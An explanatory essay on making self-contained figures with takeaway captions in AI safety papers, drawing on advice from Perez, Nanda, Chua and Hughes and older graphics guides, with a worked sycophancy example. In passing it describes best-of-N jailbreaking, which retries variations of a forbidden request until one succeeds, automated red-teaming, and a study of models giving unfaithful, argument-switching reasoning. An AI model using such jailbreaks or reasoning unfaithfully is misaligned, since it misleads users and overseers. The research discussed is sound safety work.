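# Self-contained figures and takeaway captions in AI safety papers

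## What do Perez and Nanda advise about figures, and why?

Readers can understand a self-contained figure from the image and its caption (called the figure legend in many life-science journals), without the main text. New researchers in AI safety, the field that studies how to keep AI systems from doing serious harm, learn a short norm for papers that says the text in a figure should be large enough to read, the caption should state the takeaway, and the figure should be self-contained. People associate this norm with Ethan Perez and Neel Nanda, who train many newcomers and publish their advice. Perez, a researcher at Anthropic, supervises experimental projects on aligning language models, which means getting them to behave as intended. Nanda works on mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to find out how neural networks compute their answers, and has supervised more than twenty papers.

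Suppose a paper reports that extra training made a chatbot less sycophantic, meaning less prone to agree with whatever the user believes. The figure has two bars, 60% before the training and 35% after. The caption "Sycophancy rate before and after training" only names what the bars plot. A takeaway caption states the conclusion the authors want readers to draw: "After extra training, the model endorses users' false beliefs less often." The figure is close to self-contained if it also explains what counts as endorsing a belief, how many questions each bar covers and what the error bars (the lines that show the uncertainty of each measured value) mean.

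Maxwell Forbes, in *The PhD Metagame*, makes the same distinction between what a figure literally shows and what a reader should think about it. Forbes grants that writing the second part down feels strange because it is interpretation rather than description, but advises doing it anyway, especially in less formal fields such as computer science, so that readers don't have to work out the point themselves. Forbes compares two captions for the same figure, one from the rejected version of a paper and one from the accepted version. In the first, a side note wasted nearly a third of the caption, while the second is almost all takeaway. This one comparison isn't enough to establish that the new wording changed the verdict.

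### Readers who stop at Figure 1

The case for this advice starts with how researchers read. In *Tips for Empirical Alignment Research* (2024), Perez tells collaborators that reading papers is generally less valuable than running experiments. If a paper is only loosely related to their project, they should read the title, the abstract and Figure 1, which is often on the first page. They should turn to the introduction only if the paper is badly written and they still don't understand it. Usually they should stop there. They should read a paper in full, perhaps with the appendix, if it directly addresses their problem, but Perez calls such papers rare.

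Perez wrote this for readers, but it also matters for writers. If readers follow his plan, most people who open a paper look at Figure 1 before they read the introduction. They won't understand a caption that relies on a term from the introduction or an abbreviation from the methods section, so the caption can assume only that they have read the abstract.

Sebastian Farquhar, another machine learning researcher, says more bluntly in *How to Write ML Papers* (2024) that many readers skip all of the writing and go straight to Figure 1. Farquhar therefore wants that figure to convey whatever matters most. In a two-column paper, Farquhar says, it should nearly always sit at the top right of the first page, across from the abstract, and in a one-column paper at the top of the second page. Farquhar also argues that neat, legible, fully labelled figures signal diligence because they take effort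 to make, and a reader may guess that authors who took care over their plots also took care over their code. Farquhar admits this is weak evidence, since some people write beautiful papers about silly research.

*Week 11*, a set of teaching notes from the Bau Lab's interpretability course, describes a paper's readers as a pyramid. Many glance at the title, fewer skim the abstract or look at the figures and captions, and few read every word. The figures and captions should therefore convey the main story on their own. The notes also caution that the few who read everything matter most because they include the reviewers, a point Perez and Farquhar leave out.

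In *Highly Opinionated Advice on How to Write ML Papers* (2025), Nanda advises spending about equal time on the abstract, the introduction, the figures and everything else. He thinks the number of readers multiplied by the time each one spends is about equal for these four parts. In a hypothetical case, if 1,000 people read the abstract for one minute each and 50 people read the body for twenty minutes each, both parts get 1,000 minutes of attention. Figures would therefore take about a quarter of the writing time, or about one week of a four-week write-up.

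Nanda says he is only half joking. The product measures where readers' attention goes, not where an extra hour of work would help most. For example, he writes in a footnote that the same reasoning would give the title a fifth of the time, but that he hasn't found a productive way to spend it. These writers also report from experience rather than counting readers, and their accounts are not fully independent, since Farquhar thanks Nanda for comments on a draft.

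Figures deserve the time because of how people read papers. Nanda's explanation for what goes wrong in them is the illusion of transparency, an author's mistaken sense that readers already know what the author knows. After months on a project, the author sees "baseline" under a bar and knows which model, prompt and dataset it means. The reader still has to work out which of many possible machine learning papers this is. Nanda raises the problem for papers in general and abstracts in particular, but it is probably worse in figures because skimmers reach them with so little context. Rereading doesn't help authors much because they already know the missing context. Nanda recommends getting extensive feedback from other people.

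### Nanda's rules for a figure

Before making a plot, Nanda advises, authors should ask exactly what they want readers to take away and how the experiment relates to the paper's main claims, then choose a chart that shows this. He warns against just putting a list of experimental results into standard plotting software. He also recommends planning the figures while the paper is still an outline and making first versions before writing the prose, partly to find out whether the results support the story.

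If one line on a graph matters most, authors can draw it dark and the others pale, or give all the others a single colour. They can also write notes on the graph. Axis titles and values must be large enough to read, and the key must clearly show what each colour, line or marker stands for.

He recommends choosing colours to suit the range of numbers in a heatmap, which shows numbers as shades in a grid. If the numbers start at zero and only go up, zero should be white and the maximum dark. If they can be positive or negative and zero is meaningful, zero should still be white, with one colour for positive numbers and another for negative ones. He also advises against using red and green for key information, because about 4% of people are red-green colour-blind.

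For Figure 1, Nanda suggests something eye-catching enough to lead a social media thread about the paper, either several key graphs combined or an explanatory diagram. One of his examples is his own paper on grokking, the apparently sudden switch from memorising to generalising that some networks make during training. The paper described the algorithm that a tiny network had learned for modular addition, which wraps around like the hours on a clock. Few readers at the time knew what reverse-engineering a network meant, and there were no standard methods to follow. Nanda calls a good diagram of the algorithm critical to explaining it, and that diagram became Figure 1.

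Nanda sets two standards for captions. In his overview of a paper's parts, he says a caption has to explain what the figure shows, give the most important technical details and spell out the "intended interpretation", including any nuance. Ideally, a reader then needs only the figure and its caption, "though this is ambitious". In his longer list of figure advice, the minimum is that the caption explains what the figure is and how to interpret it, or at least tells readers where in the text to look. A caption that ends "Section 4 explains how we scored the answers" meets the minimum but not the ideal.

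The difference between the two is useful because some measurements need a page of definitions, and a caption that included them all would be too long for the skimming reader it is meant to help. Nanda also notes that authors can often fit a fair amount of information into one graph by varying the size, shape and colour of the markers on a scatterplot. The key or caption has to explain each of these choices, so a denser plot is harder to make self-contained.

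Nanda's "intended interpretation" comes close to a rule that captions should state the takeaway, but he does not require it to appear in the first sentence or any other fixed place. The takeaway matters more in his advice on choosing the plot, before the caption is written. He notes that his advice comes mostly from interpretability papers, and he says in a footnote that it describes an ideal he does not claim to follow himself.

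### What Perez has written

Perez's tips are for highly experimental work on language models and exclude interpretability, so they cover research mostly outside Nanda's experience. He discusses plots mainly as a way to keep a team informed. In his list of what strong collaborators do, he gives rough weights of 70% to getting ideas to work quickly, 20% to driving the project's direction and 5% to communicating ideas clearly. For clear communication, he wants messages and plots that take very little time to process and need few follow-up questions. The weights rate people across a whole project, so they are weak evidence of how much a figure matters when writing a paper.

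Perez comes closest to a rule of self-containment in his advice about Slack, the chat service where his projects run. If an update needs background, he wants all of it in the message. He supervises many projects and often forgets the details of the last experiment, and other people on the channel may never have heard them. One or two missing details about the set-up, which the writer may wrongly assume are obvious, can make a result impossible to interpret, and it may be another twelve hours or more before he next looks at the channel.

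Perez also says that many plots of language model results, perhaps most, should have one or both axes on a logarithmic scale, because this can turn a power law into a straight line. If y = ax^b, then log y = log a + b log x, which is a line with slope b when both axes are logarithmic. His example is best-of-N jailbreaking, an attack that keeps trying variations of a forbidden request until one succeeds. He and his co-authors saw a power law only after they replaced the attack success rate with its negative logarithm and plotted both that and the computing effort on log scales.

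He offers this as a way for researchers to notice trends in their own data. It also helps readers, who could not have seen the straight line on ordinary axes even if the caption described it. But few people can interpret the resulting vertical axis unaided, so the caption needs to include more explanation.

For advice on writing papers, Perez refers readers to "Easy Paper Writing Tips", a separate page on his website. He describes it as mostly tips on style and clarity, with links to more substantial guides at the bottom. He recommends it to anyone who writes for a machine learning audience and requires it for every paper where he is the main supervisor. He also names his own recent first-author papers as examples to imitate, particularly the one on red-teaming, which uses language models to search other language models for harmful behaviour.

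### The same norm in weekly meetings

Perez also asks his collaborators to present results each week as a slideshow, with all the plots, tables and text they want to discuss. *Tips On Empirical Research Slides*, by James Chua and John Hughes, describes how to do that well. Both came through MATS, a programme that pairs new AI safety researchers with mentors. Chua worked under Owain Evans, who runs a research group, and Hughes worked under Perez.

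They assume the reader is a mentor who has several meetings that day and no energy left for a complicated chart. The plot should therefore be as large as possible on the slide, which also helps because video calls blur small text. Each bar should be labelled with its value, as in their running example on sycophancy (51.4% and 41.6%), so that the audience doesn't have to check the vertical axis. The axis label should show whether higher or lower is better. They limit bar charts to three to five colours, a much plainer style than the many-layered scatterplots that Nanda allows.

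Chua and Hughes want every chart to include the prompt, the text that the researchers gave the model, shortened if necessary with the full version at the back of the deck. They also want error bars. For a proportion p measured on N samples, they multiply the standard error, √(p(1−p)/N), by 1.96 to get a 95% confidence interval. With ten samples, a bar near 50% is uncertain by plus or minus 31 percentage points or so, and a gap like the one between 51.4% and 41.6% is almost no evidence of a real difference. With 1,000 samples, the uncertainty falls to about 3 points and the gap is convincing. They call the formula a quick heuristic because it ignores other sources of variation, such as the wording of the prompt.

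Chua and Hughes want the "raw ingredients" on the slide, such as prompts and error bars, so that the people in the room can criticise the experiment, since the presenter's conclusions might be wrong. This is a better argument for self-contained figures than saving time, because it lets readers check the takeaway instead of having to trust it. Chua and Hughes still allow a slide to state the takeaway, as long as the plot stays readable.

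A commenter objected that crummy slides are fine and that nobody should spend an hour to save an audience five minutes. That is right for a meeting with one mentor, but for a paper with 1,000 readers, saving each of them five minutes saves more than eighty hours in total. Chua's experience partly answers the objection even for meetings. A deck took one or two days at first and half a day later, and making the decks improved the experiments because drawing the charts revealed wide error bars and missing control conditions.

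### From advice to instruction files

By 2026 this advice was also reaching AI assistants that help researchers write. On 11 January 2026, Maksym Andriushchenko, who leads the AI Safety and Alignment group at the ELLIS Institute Tübingen, published the GitHub gist *Comprehensive ML Paper Writing Guide*. It is a CLAUDE.md file of standing instructions that tell Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, how to write and polish papers. The guide draws on public advice from Nanda, Perez, Jakob Foerster and Jacob Steinhardt.

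The file combines the four advisers' advice without marking who supplied which line. Some lines are easy to trace, such as the instruction that a caption give context, nuance, intended interpretation and key technical detail, which comes almost word for word from Nanda's post. Other lines aren't in his post, such as the rule that axis text be at least as large as the paper's text, or the claim that most readers use the first-page figure to decide whether to keep reading. Those could come from any of the other three advisers, so the file is poor evidence of what Perez recommends.

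Andriushchenko keeps Nanda's ideal, including the word "ideally", but omits the remark that it is ambitious and the fallback of telling readers where in the text to look. Another instruction file, Orchestra Research's *Research Paper Writing*, comes installed by default with Hermes, an AI agent from Nous Research, and covers everything from designing experiments to submitting the paper. It requires captions that a reader can understand without the main text, with no "ideally" and no fallback, and it bans titles inside the figure because the caption serves that purpose. The file probably draws on Nanda too, because it tells the agent to settle the "what", the "why" and the "so what" of a paper, and it uses "why" in Nanda's unusual sense, for the evidence behind a claim.

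## How do you make a figure that stands on its own?

Suppose a team wants to know whether extra training makes a language model less sycophantic. In each test prompt, a user states a false belief. The model agrees with the user in 51% of 500 prompts before the training and in 42% of 500 different prompts after it. The team wants a figure of this result that makes sense to someone who has read only the abstract.

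### Text that survives shrinking

Text in a figure shrinks with the image. The authors set the font size on the plotting canvas, and then the typesetting program scales the whole canvas to fit the column:

printed size = font size in the plot × (printed width ÷ drawn width)

If you draw a plot 11 inches wide with 10-point labels and place it in a 5.5-inch column, the labels print at 5 points, half the size of ordinary 10-point body text. In a two-column paper with 3.25-inch columns, they print at about 3 points. This is easy to miss because the plot looks fine when it fills your screen.

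One fix is to draw the plot 5.5 inches wide from the start and insert it without scaling, so that a 9-point label prints at 9 points. The other is to keep the 11-inch canvas and double the font sizes, line widths and marker sizes, since they all shrink when the figure is scaled down. Drawing at the final size is easier to keep up because every figure can use the same settings. Either way, the team should check the finished PDF at 100% zoom, because some plotting software trims the margins when saving, which changes the width. *Paper writing tips / nitpicks*, a list aimed at machine learning conference papers, recommends vector formats such as PDF, which stay sharp when readers zoom in but don't make a 5-point label print any larger.

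Nanda asks only that axis text be large enough to read. Aaditya Ramdas, in *Checklist for effectively writing papers in stat-ML*, says text inside a figure should be almost as large as the other text but no larger, which means roughly 8 to 10 points if the body text is 10-point. Andriushchenko's instruction file makes the body text size the minimum, so only text of exactly that size satisfies both rules. Ramdas doesn't explain the upper limit, but oversized labels take space from the data and start to overlap. Shrinking text from 10 points to 9 matters much less than shrinking it from 9 to 5.

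### Drawing the claim

The team claims that agreement with false beliefs fell by 9 percentage points. Two bars can show this, with "before training" and "after training" written underneath so that the plot needs no key. The vertical axis starts at zero and is labeled "Prompts in which the model agreed with a false belief (%)". A bracket between the bars, marked "−9 points", shows the drop even to readers who skip the caption.

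A different claim would need a different plot. If the team wanted to show that agreement keeps falling as training continues, two bars would not be enough, whatever the caption said. The team would need to put the amount of training on the horizontal axis and draw a line through the results.

Jack Baker's *Paper formatting advice* (2021), whose examples come from earthquake engineering, warns against abbreviations in figures because readers may have to search the paper for their definitions. Spelling a term out often takes little space. For example, "Before training" has as many characters as "Pre-FT baseline". In plots with several lines, Ramdas wants the lines to differ in more than one way, such as by colour, dash pattern and marker shape, which helps readers who can't tell the colours apart.

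Authors can also remove too much from a figure. An extreme case is a figure with only a downward arrow and the words "less sycophancy". It looks a little like evidence but contains no data, so readers have to take the claim on trust. If one sentence could replace the figure, the authors have probably removed too much.

The two-bar chart comes close to failing this test, because "agreement fell from 51% to 42%" reports everything in it except the error bars. The team could add one of the prompts, with the model's answers before and after training, so that readers can see what counts as agreement. It could also draw separate pairs of bars for beliefs about health, history and politics, to show whether the whole fall came from one topic. If neither helps, the team can put the result in a sentence and use the space for another figure.

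### Writing the caption

A weak caption would be "Results on the test set". It leaves out which results, which test and what the reader should conclude. A full version might be:

> Extra training makes the model agree less often with users' false beliefs. Bars show the share of prompts in which the model endorsed a false belief stated by the user, before the extra training (51% of 500 prompts) and after it (42% of 500 different prompts). Error bars are 95% confidence intervals for each rate. The 9-point fall has a 95% confidence interval of 3 to 15 points. We trained only one model, once. Section 4 explains how we scored the answers.

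The caption opens with the takeaway, followed by what the team measured and on how many prompts. It must identify the type of error bar because the same line could represent a standard error or a 95% interval, which is about twice as long. Ramdas wants figures in general to have error bars and, if these are negligible, wants the reason given in the caption.

The sentence about training one model once states the main limitation. Without it, readers could assume the result holds for language models in general. Pointing to Section 4 is the fallback Nanda suggests for details that would take too long to explain in the caption.

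### Working out the uncertainty

The numbers in the caption come from the standard-error formula that Chua and Hughes recommend for slides, √(p(1−p)/N). The standard error is √(0.51 × 0.49 / 500) before training and √(0.42 × 0.58 / 500) after, both about 2.2 percentage points. Adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors gives 95% intervals of roughly 47% to 55% before training and 38% to 46% after.

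But the takeaway is about the fall, and a commenter on Chua and Hughes's post advises computing the error bar on the difference itself. For two independent samples, the standard error of the difference is √(2.2² + 2.2²), or about 3.1 points. The 95% interval for the fall is 9 ± 6.2 points, or roughly 3 to 15.

Readers can't reliably judge the difference from the two bars. If the second rate had been 44%, the separate intervals would overlap, and many readers would conclude that nothing had changed. But the interval for the 7-point fall would be about 1 to 13 points, which excludes zero.

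Excluding zero is a lenient standard. If the training had no effect, a gap of at least 9 points would appear by chance about 0.4% of the time (p ≈ 0.004). In *Highly Opinionated Advice on How to Write ML Papers*, Nanda advises scepticism about exploratory results unless p is below 0.001. The team would need about 660 prompts in each group for the same fall to meet that threshold.

The calculation also assumes that the samples are independent. If the team used the same 500 prompts both times, it should compare the answers prompt by prompt, and the formula above would usually overstate the uncertainty. It is more dangerous if the 500 prompts cover only 50 false beliefs, each worded ten ways. If the model responds the same way to all ten wordings, the team effectively has only 50 observations per group, and the interval runs from a 10-point rise to a 28-point fall.

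If the prompts used before and after training are different, the second set might be easier, so the team should divide the prompts between the two sets at random. Even then, the interval doesn't include variation between runs, so the caption has to say that there was only one training run.

### Where to put the takeaway

The invented caption opens with the takeaway, but Forbes would put it last, after the literal description. In *How to Get Your Paper Accepted*, he calls this the best paper-writing hack he has ever learned. With this order, readers learn what the bars are before they read a claim about them, but anyone who reads only the first sentence misses the takeaway. In later papers, Forbes printed a bold "Takeaway:" label, which helps skimmers find the takeaway anywhere in the caption. He omits the takeaway when it feels forced, as in a figure that only shows examples of a system's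 output.

Others would keep interpretation out of the caption. *Paper writing tips / nitpicks* says captions should only describe the data, while the main text puts the results in context. Baker also interprets figures in the main text, but accepts that some fields and journals put some interpretation in captions, and asks authors to be consistent.

This works for people who read the paper in order, but not for the many who see Figure 1 before the main text, so opening with the takeaway seems best there. The order probably matters less in later figures. None of these writers report testing one order against another.

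### Testing the figure on someone else

The last step is to show the figure and caption to someone who hasn't read the paper and ask what the figure shows. Asking "Is this clear?" is less useful because people tend to say yes. A good answer for the invented example would be "After some training, a chatbot went along with people's mistakes a bit less often." If the person says the model became less accurate, the axis label needs work. Nanda suggests checking a whole project in a similar way, by describing it aloud and asking the listener to repeat it back.

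Forbes sets a harder standard for Figure 1: it should make sense even without its caption. The team can test this by covering the caption, asking what the image shows, then uncovering the caption and asking again. Even when Forbes was best at making these figures, each one typically went through ten drafts before submission.

Authors can't run this test on themselves because they can't forget what they know. Psychologists call this the curse of knowledge, and it is closely related to Nanda's illusion of transparency. *The Curse of Knowledge in Visual Data Communication* (Xiong, van Weelden and Franconeri, 2019) tested whether the curse affects how people see graphs.

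In their main design, students read a story about an election in a small European country and then looked at a line graph of support for four parties. Each of the story's three versions drew attention to a different pattern in the same graph, such as the top two parties nearly swapping places. The researchers then told the students to ignore what they knew and predict what people who had never heard the story would notice most.

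Each student listed five predictions and matched them, where possible, to five patterns the researchers had chosen in advance. A pattern scored 5 if the student ranked it first and 0 if it didn't appear. The table compares the patterns in the student's own story with the other patterns.

| Experiment | Students | Patterns in the story | Other patterns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line graph, story with highlighted graph | 18 | 2.63 | 0.87 |
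| Line graph, story without highlighting | 29 | 2.48 | 1.79 |
| Line graph, narrower instructions | 21 | 3.26 | 1.80 |
| Bar graph, new stories | 17 | 4.29 | 3.38 |

All four differences were statistically significant, though the one without highlighting was the weakest (p = 0.035). The researchers didn't show the graph to uninformed viewers, so they couldn't measure how wrong any prediction was. But the imagined viewers were the same whichever story a student had read, so any change in predictions between stories meant that students were using knowledge those viewers wouldn't have.

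The samples were small, all the participants were students, and none had made the graphs. Xiong and colleagues expect the effect to be stronger in people who make the graphs, since they know the data better, but they didn't test this. The students had known their story for only a few minutes, though, while an author has usually known the result for months. Xiong and colleagues recommend outside criticism as a remedy, but say this is speculative too.

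Time away from the paper may help a little. Forbes says that waiting a month or two for reviews made it possible to see an old Figure 1 afresh. Time away can also expose a bad figure. Years after publishing one complicated table, Forbes had forgotten its intended takeaway and thought it would be hard to work out again.

### Two published examples

In *Tips for Empirical Alignment Research*, Perez recommends the red-teaming paper *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022). The caption of that paper's Figure 1 is the word "Overview" followed by a single sentence, which explains that a language model generates test cases, the target model replies, and a classifier finds the cases that fail.

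In a blog post about the paper, Perez and colleagues use a diagram to show one model writing prompts, another answering them, and a classifier marking each answer with a green tick or a red cross. The crosses appear under headings such as "Offensive" and "Data Leakage", which show what counts as a failure. A newcomer can understand the method from the image and caption in under a minute.

They can't find out whether it worked. According to the paper's results, 500,000 generated questions drew 18,444 offensive replies from a chatbot with 280 billion parameters, a rate of 3.7%. One version of the question-writing model, trained by reinforcement learning to provoke offensive replies, succeeded more than 40% of the time. A takeaway caption could have been:

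> One language model can find thousands of offensive replies from another without people writing the questions. Here, a model writes questions, a chatbot answers them, and a classifier flags offensive replies. In our first test, the classifier flagged the replies to 3.7% of 500,000 questions.

The omission matters little for readers who follow Perez's reading plan, because the abstract next to the figure already mentions tens of thousands of offensive replies. But Figure 2 has no takeaway either. Its caption explains the axes and colours of a scatterplot that compares ways of generating questions, and readers have to go to the text to learn that the methods better at provoking offensive replies tend to produce less diverse questions. Perez offers this paper as an example of his writing guidelines, so it is some evidence that he doesn't think every caption needs a takeaway.

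Nanda's list of diagrams he likes includes one from a paper he co-wrote, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*. The paper is about whether the reasoning a model writes out reflects how it reached its answer. The diagram is simple, mostly the text of two questions and the model's answers. One question is whether the Ajay River in India is south of Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina, and the other is the reverse. The model answers no to both.

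The caption in the 2026 conference version, which may differ from the one Nanda saw, opens with the takeaway that Gemini 2.5 Flash switches arguments when it answers opposite questions about geography. It then explains each side of the diagram. The model compares hemispheres for the first question, but for the second it argues that "south of" means little for places on different continents. It answered no to the first question 198 times out of 200 and to the second 126 times out of 200. The caption ends with a definition of unfaithful reasoning and a pointer to an appendix.

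Because the caption includes the counts, readers can work out the uncertainty themselves. For 126 out of 200, the simple formula gives 63% ± 7 points. The formula often fails near 0% or 100%, and for 198 out of 200 it gives an interval that extends above 100%. The Wilson interval, which works better for extreme rates, gives about 96% to 99.7%.

This figure doesn't show how often the behaviour happens. The example is one pair of questions, and the authors tested 4,834 pairs on each model. Nanda advises that one trustworthy example is enough to prove that something exists, but that authors should otherwise report how selectively they chose their examples. The caption leaves out how the authors chose this one. It also presents the inconsistency as a mismatch with the model's internal process, although the authors acknowledge in the main text that they "have not definitively established the direction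 of causality". A short clause in the caption could have stated that limit.

Figure 2 of the same paper shows the missing rates, with a bar for each model. In the caption, Arcuschin and colleagues define what counts as an unfaithful pair and explain that the error bars are 95% intervals, calculated by repeatedly resampling the question pairs. The caption has no takeaway, though one sentence would have been enough: "Every model we tested gave some unfaithful answers, from 0.04% of question pairs to 13%."

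## Where do these rules come from, and do older guides agree?

All three rules appear in older guides to scientific graphics, but the guides disagree on some of them. The idea that a figure should explain itself is more than a century old. In *Joint Committee on Standards for Graphic Presentation* (1915), representatives of American scientific societies, professional associations and government bureaus proposed seventeen rules for diagrams. Under the last rule, a title should be "as clear and complete as possible", with subtitles or descriptions where they help. The committee's chairman, the engineer Willard Brinton, had been stricter in his own earlier rules, requiring a title so complete and clear that nobody could misinterpret the chart.

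The committee's example is a chart titled "Aluminum Castings Output of Plant No. 2, by Months, 1914". Two sentences underneath explain that the output is in short tons and excludes sales of scrap aluminium. Someone who saw only this chart would know what it measures, where and when, but couldn't tell from the title whether 1914 was a good year for castings. None of the seventeen rules requires a conclusion. The committee did want the numbers shown, either on the diagram or in a table next to it, much as Chua and Hughes want a value on every bar. According to Info We Trust, which has reissued the rules, they appeared again ten years later in a statistics primer for teachers.

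Later writers explicitly ask for figures that stand alone. *Preparing effective medical illustrations for publication (Part 2)* calls this the key principle and adds that readers should ideally understand an illustration even without its caption, which is what Forbes wants from Figure 1. Celia Elliott (2021), in *Effective Figure Captions for Technical Documents*, gives physics students much the same reason as Perez, which is that scientists read the abstract, scan the conclusions and glance at the figures.

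One of Elliott's bad examples is a caption for a series of images of water under high pressure. It uses the abbreviation dDAC without defining it (dynamic diamond-anvil cell, the device that squeezes the sample). It also leaves out what the sample is, the pressure range, how much time passes, and what the black spots are. A specialist might guess some of this, but few people would guess that the spots are ruby chips for calibrating the pressure.

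For "Graphs in Scientific Publications" (1984), William Cleveland, a statistician at Bell Laboratories, checked every graph in one volume of the journal *Science* and found errors in 30% of them. He counted drawing and printing mistakes, as well as items that readers couldn't tell apart or that nobody had explained. We can't infer today's error rate from one volume of one journal published more than forty years ago, but authors, reviewers and editors had all missed these errors. Cleveland also surveyed 57 journals and found far more graphs in the natural sciences than in mathematics or the social sciences, which may be why biologists and physicists wrote so many of the later guides.

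### Tufte's different remedy

In *The Visual Display of Quantitative Information*, first published in 1983, Edward Tufte complains that readers' eyes have to dart back and forth between a graphic and the words that explain it. He recommends writing short messages on the plot itself, labelling outliers and interesting points, and building the caption and key into the design. He also recommends spelling words out, labelling lines directly so that the plot needs no key, and avoiding red and green for essential contrasts. Nanda and Baker give some of the same advice decades later.

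But Tufte wants authors to run data graphics into the text wherever possible, and he calls them "paragraphs about data". If the text comes back to a graph several times, he would consider printing it again each time. He dislikes even the phrase "See Fig. 2". Perez's typical reader, though, never gets to the paragraph where Tufte would put the graph, so the caption has to explain what that paragraph would have explained.

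Tufte considers a sentence a poor way to show more than two numbers, and he prefers a table to a graph for many small data sets. By that standard, the two sycophancy rates belong in a sentence.

### How large should the text be?

The rule about large text has the least support in the older guides. The 1915 committee's rule on lettering is about its direction, which should let people read it from the bottom or right-hand edge of the diagram. Tufte says the type can be quite small, because labels are short and won't tire readers the way a long text would.

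Later guides are stricter about text size. *Ten simple rules to create biological network figures for communication* calls for labels at least as large as the caption text. Grainger, in *Tables and Figures*, a guide for students at Oxford, wants the main text in a figure to match the body text in size and style. The open-access publisher PLOS allows only 8- to 12-point type in its instructions to authors, *Figures*.

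Tufte's argument about fatigue is probably right for a few words at 7 or 8 points, but it doesn't justify 3-point labels, which most people can't read on paper.

Large text matters more in a talk than in a paper. In 1932, according to *Engineering and Scientific Charts for Lantern Slides*, the American Standards Association approved a recommended practice specifically for projected charts. *Ten Simple Rules for Better Figures* (Rougier, Droettboom and Bourne, 2014) recommends a different figure for each medium and advises against pasting a paper's figure into a talk unchanged. An audience sees a slide briefly, from a distance, while listening to the speaker, so the figure needs thicker lines, bigger text and less detail. Journal readers can zoom in and look for as long as they need.

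Caltech (2024) applies the same idea to captions. Its handout shows a figure with two captions, one for an article and one for a poster. The article's caption has more detail because the author isn't there to answer questions.

Rougier and colleagues write for a patient journal reader, while Perez's reader is in a hurry. Someone who gives Figure 1 half a minute treats it much like a slide, so Rougier and colleagues' advice for talks suits Figure 1 better than their advice for articles. Later figures can be denser.

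### From complete titles to stated conclusions

The takeaway caption is newer than the complete title, but it is at least forty years old. In *The Elements of Graphing Data* (1985), Cleveland asks authors to write captions that describe everything in the graph, draw attention to the important features of the data and state the conclusions. For the sycophancy chart, an author following this advice would explain that each bar shows how often the model agreed with a false belief, point out the drop from 51% to 42% and conclude that the extra training reduced sycophancy. Nanda's standard for captions, which includes technical details and the "intended interpretation", adds little to Cleveland's.

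Rougier and colleagues agree with Nanda that authors should settle on the message before they draw anything. They ask less of the caption, which should explain how to read the figure and supply whatever the drawing can't. They compare it to the explanation you would give in front of a poster, except that you have to guess people's questions in advance. Their own captions do more than this. One describes how a part of the brainstem maps the visual field, and ends by pointing out that the map greatly enlarges the centre of gaze, "which is the main message of the figure".

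*Ten simple rules for structuring papers* (Mensh and Kording, 2017) recommends that a figure's title state the conclusion of the analysis and that the rest of the caption explain how the authors reached it, because many readers skip straight from the abstract to the figures.

This is a little surprising, because for most of a paper they recommend the opposite order: context, then content, then conclusion. They warn that leading with results can make readers sceptical, since they may lack the context that makes a claim credible. They don't discuss this tension, but one reasonable resolution is that readers who come from the abstract already have some context. Forbes's order, with the takeaway at the end, may work better for those who find the figure elsewhere and don't have that context.

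In *Some Tips for Writing Science*, Carandini (2022) recommends asserting something and then justifying it, because this suits both rushed readers, who can stop after the assertion, and close colleagues, who want the details. He says that putting all the facts first and the message last "assumes tremendous commitment from the reader". He is writing about paragraphs, but the argument carries over easily to captions, and he also thinks that people should ideally be able to understand a paper from its title, abstract and figures.

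Machine learning papers have never followed one caption style. In *Scientific Writing*, a lecture for language-processing students at Edinburgh, Keller (2023) asks for figures that make sense with only their captions, then has the students criticise the famous 2017 paper that introduced the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models. That paper uses both styles. Its Figure 1 has only a label, "The Transformer - model architecture," while the caption of its main results table gives a full takeaway, that the Transformer translates better than earlier models at a fraction of the training cost.

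### Should captions leave the interpretation out?

Some editors and teachers reject takeaway captions. Grainger tells students to give a general description in the caption and put the interpretation in the text. The Journal of Weather Modification also tells authors to put their interpretation and conclusions in the text, even though it requires self-contained captions. Each caption must describe the figure completely, make sense without the text and define every acronym, including those already defined in the text.

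The *Bulletin of the American Meteorological Society* (BAMS) divides content between the caption and the main text in a similar way, though it doesn't forbid takeaways. Its editors want the caption, not the main text, to explain how to read the figure. They also tell authors to interpret their findings for the reader and not to assume that "a figure speaks for itself".

PLOS, by contrast, asks for a "descriptive" title of at most fifteen words and makes everything after the title optional, so authors may include a takeaway but don't have to. Its instructions also ask authors to describe a figure's key messages and to make the figure understandable without the text. They advise against long descriptions of methods in captions, but Mensh and Kording, who published in a PLOS journal, want most of the caption to explain how the authors did the analysis.

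The argument for keeping interpretation out of captions is that an observation can stay true after its explanation is rejected. Suppose the sycophancy caption said that training made the model more honest, when the chart shows only that the model agreed less often with false beliefs. The model might now disagree with everyone, including users who are right. The main text has room to raise this possibility and report a test with true beliefs, but a caption usually doesn't. If the caption reports only what the team measured, a reader who rejects the team's explanation can still use the figure.

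Tufte warns that words on and around a graphic are "sometimes all too effective" in telling viewers where to look. When the purpose is to explore data, he wants the words to explain how to read the design and leave readers to find the content themselves. He does not object to directing viewers when the finding is settled. Many results in AI safety papers fall between these two cases, because the authors are confident but nobody has repeated the experiment.

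But people who skip the main text will draw some conclusion from the figure anyway, and it may be worse than the stated one. *Figures in clinical trial reports* recommends that figures often state the main inferences, with estimates, confidence intervals and p-values, because the picture alone can mislead. For instance, overlapping error bars can make readers miss a real difference. Readers who distrust a stated takeaway can check it against the figure if it shows enough of the data. Experiments would be needed to find out whether skimming readers do so.

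Much of this dispute goes away if authors separate Cleveland's important features from his conclusions. "The model agreed with false beliefs in 42% of prompts after training, down from 51%" gives skimmers the main result without going beyond the measurements. "Extra training makes the model agree less often" is a causal claim, so it also depends on how the team ran the test. "Extra training makes the model more honest" needs evidence that isn't in the figure. The objection to takeaways is much stronger against the honesty claim than against the plain statement of the drop, though a strict editor might cut both.

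### What is new in the AI safety advice

Very little of the advice on making a clear figure is new. In 2017, Mensh and Kording told authors to divide their time according to how many people see each part of a paper. They also called the author "the world's least qualified person" to judge the writing as a newcomer would, which is close to what Nanda means by the illusion of transparency. Rougier and colleagues warned against the default settings of plotting software in 2014. Showing the prompt beside the chart, as Chua and Hughes advise, is newer because it only makes sense for experiments on language models.

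The bigger change is in the purpose of Figure 1. The 1915 committee assumed that readers already had the diagram and needed to understand it. Nanda also wants the figure to attract readers by leading a social media thread. Some guides fall between these positions. Rougier and colleagues expected a striking figure to draw more attention to an article, and *Ten simple rules for typographically appealing scientific texts* recommends concept figures and graphical abstracts (single images that sum up a paper) to attract readers, though it says their effect on citations is unclear.

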